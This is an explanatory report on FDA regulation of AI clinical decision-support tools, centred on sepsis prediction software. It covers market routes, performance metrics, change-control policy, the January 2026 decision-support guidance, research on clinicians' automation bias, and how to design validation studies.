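# Medical-device-style regulation of AI decision-support systems: validation, documentation, change control and monitoring

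## What device regulation asks of software, and how it came to cover tools that learn

Medical device regulation governs the sale of products for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, from tongue depressors to heart valves. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it. Under the legal definition, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) reproduces, an article can be a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", and software can meet that test. A growing share of such software uses machine learning, which derives rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Much of this software supports decisions by giving a clinician a score, a warning or a recommendation about a patient, and the clinician decides what to do.

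Tools for detecting sepsis, an overwhelming immune reaction to infection that damages organs, are a good example. At least 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 of them die in the hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. Hospitals therefore turned to software that searches patient records for patterns that suggest sepsis. They began using it before FDA had reviewed any such software, as MedTech Dive noted in 2024 when the agency authorized its first AI tool for detecting sepsis.

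That tool was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis. It takes up to 22 values from a patient's record (age, vital signs, blood tests) and returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. Its maker has to say what the tool is for, show that it works, document it, decide how to handle later changes, watch how it performs in hospitals and correct what goes wrong. FDA (2024) made most of these tasks binding in its order of April 2, 2024. Prenosis, and any company that later sells a tool of the same type, must test its tool on representative patients whose data were not used in training. It must also show that clinicians can read the output correctly, describe the data and the results for subgroups in the labeling, and run a monitoring plan that includes telling users how the tool currently performs. A plan for future changes is optional under the order.

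### Intended use, risk class and route to market

Most of a maker's obligations follow from the intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the tool is for, who should use it and on which patients. Prenosis offers the ImmunoScore for adults in whom a clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which FDA (2026) cleared on April 30, 2026, monitors every adult from arrival to discharge, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and puts a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the record. Both tools look for sepsis within 24 hours, but they are intended for different patients and so call for different evidence. A hospital that ran the ImmunoScore in intensive care would be outside what Prenosis has tested, and the tool's stated limitations include that setting.

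US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Every device must meet general controls (registration and listing with FDA, truthful labeling, and good manufacturing practice), and these are enough for class I devices, which carry the least risk. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which FDA writes for each type of device; the conditions on the ImmunoScore are an example. Class III is for the highest-risk devices, for which general and special controls are not enough. Both sepsis tools are in class II. FDA recognized that a wrong score could delay treatment or cause unnecessary treatment, and that clinicians might rely too heavily on the tool, but concluded that special controls gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

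The class largely settles the route to market, of which there are three.

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, the predicate. It must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
- **De Novo classification.** This route is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. FDA creates a new device type and sets the controls for it, and later makers can use the device as their predicate.
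- **Premarket approval (PMA).** The maker of a class III device must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The ImmunoScore went through De Novo. Bayesian Health then named it as the predicate for a 510(k), although the newer tool uses 115 inputs instead of 22, updates continuously instead of giving a single result, and covers patients not suspected of having sepsis. FDA accepted that these differences left the intended use unchanged, so a device can differ considerably from its predicate and still be found equivalent.

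Review is not always fast either. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports median review times, for AI devices up to mid-2024, of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval, though the last figure is based on only four devices. The ImmunoScore's review took eleven months. The Bayesian Health tool's took almost fourteen, from March 6, 2025 to April 30, 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

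### The quality system

Authorization applies to a product, whereas the quality system is the set of written procedures a company follows to design, test, change and repair what it sells. Since February 2026, the US Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality-system standard for device makers.

For software, the important parts are design controls and corrective action. Under design controls, the maker writes down what the tool must do, tests the design against those requirements, reviews and approves every change, and keeps a record in the device's file. Corrective action starts when something fails. If a hospital laboratory renames a blood test and the sepsis tool stops receiving the result, the maker has to find the cause, fix it, check whether other hospitals have the same fault and take steps to prevent a recurrence. Adverse events go to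 FDA under a separate reporting rule. FDA pointed out in its letter to Bayesian Health that the maker must review, approve and document changes even when they need no new submission. Much of what happens to a learning tool after sale therefore depends on the maker's own procedures, because FDA does not review these changes beforehand.

### Measuring performance

Bayesian Health tested its tool on 7,732 hospital encounters (visits or stays) at four hospitals. FDA's summary of the study, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, reports 233 encounters with sepsis, about 3%. The tool flagged 185 of those within 24 hours of onset, and it left 6,715 of the 7,499 others without a flag. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded, the results look like this:

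| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 24 | 101 | 125 |
| No flag in time | 6 | 869 | 875 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 24 of 30, or 80% (79.4% before rounding). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 869 of 970, or about 90%. A clinician looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that this patient has sepsis. This is the *positive predictive value*, here 24 of 125, or 19%. Roughly four in five flagged patients do not have sepsis, even though the sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

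The summary itself gives a lower value, 11.7% (221 correct flags out of 1,895), because it counts flags rather than patients. The tool can flag one person many times, and a flag on a septic patient counts as false if it falls outside the 24-hour window. Both figures are correct, but a buyer comparing two tools has to check which figure each maker reports.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is:

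PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The formula gives 19% at a prevalence of 3% and 65% at a prevalence of 20%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. About one in five patients in the study behind the ImmunoScore had sepsis, because clinicians already suspected it in every patient. The same flag would be far more likely to be correct for those patients than for everyone who comes to an emergency department, which is one reason the intended use matters so much.

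Bayesian Health had also set acceptance criteria in advance. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity passed easily, but sensitivity failed, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. FDA still cleared the device, based on what the summary describes as the totality of its performance, including the results for individual flags. Missing a preset criterion therefore does not automatically prevent 510(k) clearance, because FDA weighs it with the other evidence.

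The ImmunoScore gives a number where the other tool gives a flag, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on which scores the user acts on. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of FDA's decision summary, gives the counts for 698 patients, 151 of them septic. A hospital that acted on every score above the Low category would catch 95% of the sepsis cases (sensitivity) but correctly exclude only 41% of the other patients (specificity). Acting only on High and Very High scores gives 82% sensitivity and 66% specificity, and acting on Very High alone gives 15% and 98%.

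The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarizes this trade-off across every possible cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The ImmunoScore reached 0.81, against a preset goal of 0.75. A hospital still has to choose a cutoff, which the AUC doesn't determine.

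A tool can rank patients well and still give scores that are wrong as probabilities. *Calibration* is the match between predicted and actual risk. Among patients whose stated risk is 20%, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. If a maker halved every score, the AUC would stay the same but the calibration would be ruined. Prenosis adjusted its model's output to fit the training outcomes, but the tool's stated limitations include a warning that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. In the validation results, scores in the Very High category start at 87.2, but only 23 of the 33 patients in that category (70%) had sepsis.

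### Products that change after review

All of these figures describe one version of a tool, on one set of patients, over one period. That causes little difficulty for a catheter, because the catheter sold next year will be the same as the one FDA reviewed and will work in much the same way. Software that learns from data fits this scheme less well.

Prenosis locked its algorithm before the validation study, so the same inputs always give the same score. A locked model can still become less accurate as the hospital around it changes. Clinicians order tests at different times, a laboratory buys a new analyzer, or a new infection spreads. If such a change lowered the specificity in the table from 90% to 85%, false flags would rise from 101 to about 146 per 1,000 patients, and the positive predictive value would fall from 19% to 14%, even though the software had not changed. In a 2025 request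 for comment, as Medical Device Network (2025) reported, FDA acknowledged that makers test many AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are not designed to predict behavior in changing surroundings.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but FDA has not reviewed the retrained model. It may catch 24 of 30 septic patients, as before, but miss a different six, perhaps all elderly or all from one ward. Under the ordinary rules, a maker must file a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily do so. The median review takes 134 days, so a company that retrained every three months would have its next submission ready before FDA had decided on the last, which gives it good reason to leave an aging model unchanged.

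### FDA policy from 2019 to 2026

FDA proposed a solution in April 2019, in a discussion paper on modifications to AI software. In the original submission, a maker would describe its planned changes and how it would test them. The agency would review this "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA followed with an action plan in 2021, according to the policy outline in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

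Plans for future changes to a device had no explicit basis in statute until December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section allows FDA to authorize such a plan along with the device, and the maker then needs no new submission for changes that follow the plan. FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024, and updated it in August 2025. In January 2025, FDA also issued draft guidance on the full life cycle of AI devices, from design to monitoring.

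That second document was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year included finalizing it and drafting a first guidance on generative AI. On August 18, FDA (2026) had released a discussion paper on generative AI that sought comment on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

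The statute, the quality system rule and the special controls for a device type are legally binding. FDA guidance contains recommendations, and a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The core duties of the sepsis tools' makers are therefore enforceable, while much of the detail on how to retrain and monitor a model is advice. Change plans are also optional, and FDA's database shows that the Bayesian Health tool has none.

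### How many devices FDA has authorized

The September 4, 2026 version of FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29. Medical Device Network reported 1,250 in autumn 2025. Of the 1,614, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5%) through De Novo and 21 (1.3%) through premarket approval, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized* (Alshahrani, 2026). Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

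The De Novo route has more influence than its small share suggests. FDA created 40 device types this way and has since used 22 of them for 181 later clearances. One type, created in 2018 for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a scan, accounts for 85 of those clearances. The controls that FDA writes for the first device of a type can therefore apply to dozens of later devices, as those for the ImmunoScore already apply to the Bayesian Health tool.

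The total counts authorizations, so a new version of an old product can appear as a new entry. Alshahrani estimates that the list holds about 1,195 distinct devices. Three quarters of the entries belong to radiology, and a quarter are imaging systems, mostly scanners with AI built in, which are very different from a risk score used on a ward. FDA compiles the list mainly by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms and does not present it as complete. The list also includes only authorized devices, so it omits software of the kind that hospitals were using for sepsis before 2024, which reached patients without any FDA review.

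## Deciding whether a tool is regulated, and how strictly

FDA regulates a decision-support tool only if it meets the legal definition of a device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of medical software from that definition, including some decision-support tools for clinicians. The exclusion for these tools, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four criteria. A tool that fails any one of them remains a device, with a risk class and a route to market like any other. The criteria apply to each software function separately, so one product can contain both excluded functions and device functions.

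FDA publishes nonbinding guidance on how it interprets the criteria, which are binding. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current version, replaced the September 2022 final guidance on January 6, 2026. FDA reissued it with a minor correction on January 29.

### The four criteria

In the order of the statute, with a short name for each, the criteria are:

1. *Inputs.* The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
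2. *Information.* It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. *Support.* It supports a health care professional, or gives the professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. *Review.* It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

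The inputs criterion depends partly on how often measurements are taken. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyzes them is a device. FDA recognizes a continuum between the two. In 2026 it added that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, but in one of its examples, hourly heart rate and oxygen readings count as a pattern even when the software takes them from the patient's record. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan itself does not.

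Under FDA's information criterion, information now qualifies if well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance to the patient's care. FDA previously looked at what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients, but this is no longer decisive.

The support criterion requires the user to be a professional. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device, although under separate policies FDA chooses not to regulate some of it. The output must also inform the professional's judgment without directing it. FDA accepts a list of options, a ranked list, or a list of possible next steps, but does not accept a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction.

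FDA recommends that makers meet the review criterion by stating who should use the tool and on which patients, identifying the inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the study results, including any patient groups in which performance is untested or uneven. The tool should also show relevant details for each patient, such as missing inputs. In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

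### What FDA changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave one specific answer failed the support criterion and was a device. FDA (2022) cited *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a tool's output when it is a single answer rather than a list. Such a tool still fails under the 2026 guidance, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements that legally apply.

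For a developer, enforcement discretion has the same effect as an exclusion, at least for now. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, pointed out that FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees the need. Bringing excluded software back under regulation is harder because the Secretary of Health and Human Services would have to issue a final order, after notice and a comment period, finding that the software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

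FDA has also deleted its 2022 statement that any risk score for a specific disease counts as a specific output, which made every such score a device. Its examples of tolerated software now include several risk scores. One predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score is a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance. FDA tolerates estimates of death within 90 days or one year of a lung transplant, but not predictions of death in the hospital that use near real-time measurements and prompt immediate action.

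The examples leave a wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days, and Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where in it FDA would start to require review. In another example, FDA treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings as a device, but gives no time window. The new policy is also hard to apply to risk scores. A probability is not a treatment option, so it is hard to say what it means for only one to be "clinically appropriate". FDA did not define the phrase, as the law firm Covington noted in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

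In 2022 a time-critical tool failed both the support and the review criteria. FDA no longer mentions urgency in its explanation of the support criterion, but it still does under the review criterion, so these tools are still devices. FDA also moved most of its passage on automation bias to the review criterion, although another law firm's note, Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), describes the passage as removed. FDA did remove the claim that single answers make automation bias more likely, which would have been difficult to reconcile with the new policy.

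### Four tools under the criteria

The table applies the 2026 guidance to four common kinds of tool.

| Tool | Inputs | Information | Support | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets, if the user can check the source | Not a device |
| Single guideline-based treatment suggestion | Meets | Meets | Fails | Has to meet | Device, but tolerated |
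| Sepsis warning | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Fails | Fails | Regulated device |
| Image reader | Fails | Fails | Fails | Makes no difference | Regulated device |

Device law does not apply to a drug-interaction alert that compares a newly prescribed drug with the patient's other drugs and warns the physician of a known interaction. The software draws on drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, and FDA recommends a direct link to them so that the physician can check the warning.

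One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the guideline leaves only one suitable drug for a patient, software that names it fails the support criterion because it gives a specific treatment output, but FDA uses its discretion not to enforce device requirements. If the guideline leaves three suitable drugs, software that names only one doesn't qualify for that discretion and is a regulated device, but it would not be a device if it listed all three. A maker can't easily sort its product this way, because the same software will be used for both kinds of patient. FDA seems to have seen the difficulty, since it also extends discretion to a diagnostic tool that gives several possibilities for some patients and a single one where the alternatives are highly improbable.

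**Sepsis warning.** FDA names sepsis in its list of devices. An alarm for a life-threatening condition is a specific output that supports an urgent decision, so the tool is not exempt from regulation. A tool that analyzes hourly vital signs is also disqualified from exemption by its inputs. FDA has held this position since its 2022 guidance. *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2022) recorded a news headline that AI sepsis warnings should be regulated as devices. The 2026 revision does not exempt ImmunoScore or the Bayesian Health tool.

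Software that marks abnormalities on a scan and grades their severity is a regulated device because its input is a medical image, however well it explains its results. FDA tolerates a tool that works only from a radiologist's written findings and turns them into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, provided that a professional reviews and finalizes the report. If the tool used those findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient, the urgency of the decision would make it a regulated device.

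### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The review criterion assumes that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will judge it for themselves. This works only if seeing the basis helps them notice when the software is wrong.

Experiments show that clinicians often don't notice when a tool is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast images, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.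 The suggestions were simulated, and a real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so the results show how radiologists respond to errors but don't estimate how many errors would reach patients.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run from June to August 2025, in which physicians trained to use AI still scored lower when its advice contained errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the participants had unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When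 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The physicians had 75 minutes, about 12 minutes per case. FDA excludes tools for urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians lack time to think, but these physicians had some time and the errors still lowered their scores. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the greater accuracy of models newer than ChatGPT-4o does not affect this result much.

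Both studies compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of each gap comes from the help that correct advice gave. They cannot show that clinicians do worse with a faulty tool than with no tool. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered the participants' accuracy significantly below the baseline.

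Research on skin disease gives a more favorable picture of physicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on 12 images each. Each participant saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms: alone, with a heat map of important image regions, with similar images, or with a written explanation from a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* covers the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

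The lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. With written explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With predictions alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The physicians had to name the disease from scratch. Wrong advice with a written explanation did not lower their accuracy in the same way, but they had little accuracy to lose, since their first answer without AI was correct in only 11.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues also found that physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

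### Whether seeing the basis helps

The evidence on explanations is mixed. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reported that clinicians in the skin study did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that when 28 clinicians were given increasing levels of explanation in breast cancer cases, more explanation did not always improve trust or performance. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found in a randomized trial of 111 medical students that misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

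By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate when the AI's predictions came with explanations than with predictions alone. The type of explanation may therefore matter a good deal. However, that result is for overall accuracy, and the review criterion exists mainly for cases in which the software is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* addresses those cases more directly. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians, but biased output removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

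The term "basis" is also hard to apply to a model that learned its rules from data. A physician can check a drug-interaction alert against the drug label, but a learned model often has no equivalent source to check. The Bayesian Health tool combines too many inputs for anyone to work through its calculation at the bedside.

In one FDA example, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and has stated its purpose, users and patients, and the use is not urgent. FDA still regards the tool as a device because the maker has not shown that the development and validation data were independent, identified the key variables behind each recommendation, or adequately disclosed the inputs. This implies that the tool might not count as a device if its maker disclosed all of this.

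Such disclosure mostly helps a clinician judge whether the tool tends to be right for similar patients. It is much weaker evidence that the tool is right about a particular patient. To judge that, the clinician needs to make an independent assessment, and the skin study suggests doing so before looking at the AI's answer. FDA does not recommend this order. The review criterion therefore works reasonably well for software that applies a published guideline, but the experiments give little reason to think that disclosure alone will prevent overreliance on learned models.

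### For and against the 2026 guidance

The main argument for the change is that the old rule produced bad software. Covington observed that developers apparently had to list several options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Adding drugs that the guideline rejects doesn't help the clinician. FDA had also relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, which many thought went further than Congress intended. Senator Bill Cassidy objected in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

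The studies above do not support the old rule either. None of them compared single answers with lists, and in the blood disease study, biased output did harm even though the physicians received lists. It is also not obvious that a tool that names the one drug a guideline recommends should require a 510(k) submission.

FDA has also made disclosure easier. It now accepts a summary of the tool's general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcomed the change because they had found the 2022 expectations virtually impossible to meet. The change particularly helps makers of complex or proprietary models, whose workings clinicians are least able to check. FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a step for AI, but the guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods a maker might summarize.

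The main objection is that more tools will reach patients without anyone outside the company having examined the evidence. Gonzalez and Newberger consider FDA's past oversight of low-risk software sometimes too conservative, but they still warned that risk scores can endanger patients if the maker has not validated them properly. A tolerated tool has to meet the review criterion, so its maker should describe its validation studies. But FDA does not check that description before sale, and it does not set controls like those it wrote for the ImmunoScore. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reported that FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it released the new guidance. The text reissued on January 29 still refers makers to the withdrawn document.

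FDA took no public comments before issuing the guidance, using a procedure meant for minor revisions. Arnold & Porter argued that changes of this size seem to call for the fuller procedure, which normally includes a comment period, and that opponents might challenge the guidance in court.

The revision affects non-urgent tools that take ordinary data from the record and return one answer. Sepsis warnings and image readers are regulated as before. Among the affected tools, the objection is much stronger for risk scores than for treatment suggestions. A physician can look up the guideline behind a suggested antibiotic but has no similar way to check a ten-year heart risk of 14%, and an error in that figure may not be discovered for years. No one knows how many such tools are in use, because makers that rely on enforcement discretion don't have to file anything with FDA.

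### Who oversees the rest

FDA keeps a limited role in overseeing software outside the device definition. The Cures Act requires a report every two years on this software's risks and benefits to health, such as FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). These reports can reveal problems, but they place no duties on makers.

A second federal regime covers electronic health record systems. According to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Regulations* (Kumar, 2026), a software vendor's guide, the federal health IT office certifies these systems, and its HTI-1 rule, in force since February 2024, adds transparency duties for decision support inside certified products, even where FDA exempts the software. Because the duties apply to certified products, they may not cover a tool that a hospital buys separately.

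States license the clinicians who use these tools, and patients can sue when care goes wrong. Arnold & Porter noted that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains whether or not FDA requires a review. But licensing boards and courts usually act after an injury, and they look at one clinician or one case at a time. That leaves the hospital or clinic that buys a tool to test it on local patients before anyone relies on it, and a small practice may have nobody who can.

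## Validating a tool before it is used

FDA uses "validation" to mean confirming that a finished device consistently does what its intended use requires. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, noted that AI developers often use the same word for curating data or tuning a model. FDA asks makers to avoid that usage in submissions. The difference also matters to buyers, because a performance figure from the tuning stage was measured on data that helped shape the model and may not hold for new patients.

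Regulators give their advice on validation in two main documents, neither of which is binding. Good Machine Learning Practice is a set of ten short principles that FDA, Health Canada and the UK medicines regulator published in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators align their rules, issued its own version in January 2025. Under the principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep test data independent of the training data, use a sound reference standard and test under clinically relevant conditions. FDA's draft life-cycle guidance, also from January 2025, explains in much more detail how to do this.

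### Designing the test

The maker first has to state a specific claim, because "detects sepsis" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the patients, the user, the output and the time window, for example that the tool flags sepsis in adults in the emergency department before anyone has started treatment. FDA recommends finalizing the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan before the study begins, even if the study uses archived data. Otherwise a maker could try several time windows and cutoffs and report only the best result.

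The next choice is the reference standard, which FDA describes as the best available representation of each patient's true condition. No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a set of criteria to the record or ask physicians to review it. If physicians decide, FDA wants to know how many took part, their qualifications, what information they had and how much they disagreed. The physicians should not see the tool's output, because a flag could sway them in a doubtful case and make the tool look more accurate than it is.

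The criteria used to define a case can distort a validation result. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a definition of sepsis that requires organ dysfunction, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. An untreated patient with sepsis therefore doesn't count as a case, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

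Test data must stay out of development. FDA asks makers to describe how they kept the test data separate, and says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. A model can learn accidental features of a site, such as the rulers in clinical photographs of melanoma. If the test photographs come from the same clinic and also contain rulers, the test will not reveal the fault. FDA also asks about any differences between the tested version and the released one, because a maker could adjust the model after seeing the test results.

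A filter that rejects poor-quality inputs can similarly make a tool look better. Suppose a skin-disease app rejects 20 of 100 photographs of diseased skin and correctly identifies 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% if the maker leaves out the rejected photographs, but 76% if the maker counts them as misses. FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and running this worst-case analysis, since a photograph the software rejects as poor quality may instead show a difficult case.

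FDA generally considers data from a single site inadequate to represent the intended patients. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and that they should be of different types, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. The maker should then report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, because good average performance can hide poor performance in one group. The study needs to be large enough to prove performance in a particular group only if the maker makes a specific claim about that group, but every group should contain a reasonable number of patients.

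The maker sets acceptance criteria before seeing the results. FDA generally expects the maker to compare one end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate, with a clinically justified goal. If the goal is a sensitivity above 80%, a tool that catches 85 of 100 cases does not meet it, because the interval runs from about 78% to 92%. A tool that catches 850 of 1,000 cases meets the goal, because the larger sample narrows the interval to about 83% to 87%. FDA also recommends testing the tool against a comparator, such as clinicians or an existing device, on the same patients, so that an easy set of cases does not make the tool look better than it is.

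### How many patients a study needs

The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity is approximately

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 after rounding up. All 139 people must have the condition. If 10% of patients have it, the maker needs about 1,390 patients, and if 2% have it, about 6,950.

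A study of this size can estimate sensitivity, but it may be too small to show that the tool meets a criterion. If the lower end of the confidence interval has to exceed 85% and the true sensitivity is exactly 90%, a study with 139 cases would fail about half the time by chance. The maker needs about 363 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Aim, if true sensitivity is 90% | True cases | Patients at 10% prevalence | Patients at 2% prevalence |
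|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate it within 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 6,950 |
| Estimate it within 2.5 points | 554 | 5,540 | 27,700 |
| Show that it exceeds 85% (80% power) | 363 | 3,630 | 18,150 |

Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. If a minority group accounts for 15% of the 139 cases, the study includes only about 21 cases from that group, and the margin of error for it is about 13 percentage points. Repeated measurements of the same patient don't help much. A tool that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day, but FDA warns that treating them as independent can make the confidence interval too narrow.

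A maker can use fewer patients by selecting known cases from an archive. A sample of 278 patients, 139 with the condition and 139 without it, gives the same precision for sensitivity. However, because half of this sample has the condition, the positive predictive value will be far higher than in practice. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the positive predictive value in this sample would be 90%.

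### How the setting changes the result

A tool with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90 produces 90 correct flags and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients in a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, a positive predictive value of 50%. In a hospital where 2% have it, the same tool produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls to about 16%, with more than five false flags for each correct one.

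A buyer can do this calculation with local prevalence before running any test. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same locally, and the later studies of the Epic Sepsis Model show how badly that assumption can fail.

### Testing the tool with its users

Everything so far concerns the software alone. The seventh Good Machine Learning Practice principle calls for attention to the performance of the "Human-AI team", and FDA's draft distinguishes two kinds of test with users. *Human factors validation* checks for errors in use that could cause serious harm. It applies when the device has a critical task, meaning one that could cause such harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. A more general *usability evaluation* checks whether users can find, understand and apply the information. For example, a nurse might mistake a missing sepsis score for a low one when the software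 had too little data to calculate it, an error that accuracy figures would not show.

For tools that help clinicians interpret images, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the tool. A tool that is accurate on its own can still fail to improve their performance if it catches only the cases they already catch.

### What different studies can show

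Retrospective tests run the tool on past records and measure how well its output matches the reference standard. They are the easiest way to cover many patients and rare conditions. They cannot show whether anyone would have acted on the output, and they can mislead if the records contain information that would not have been available when the prediction was needed.

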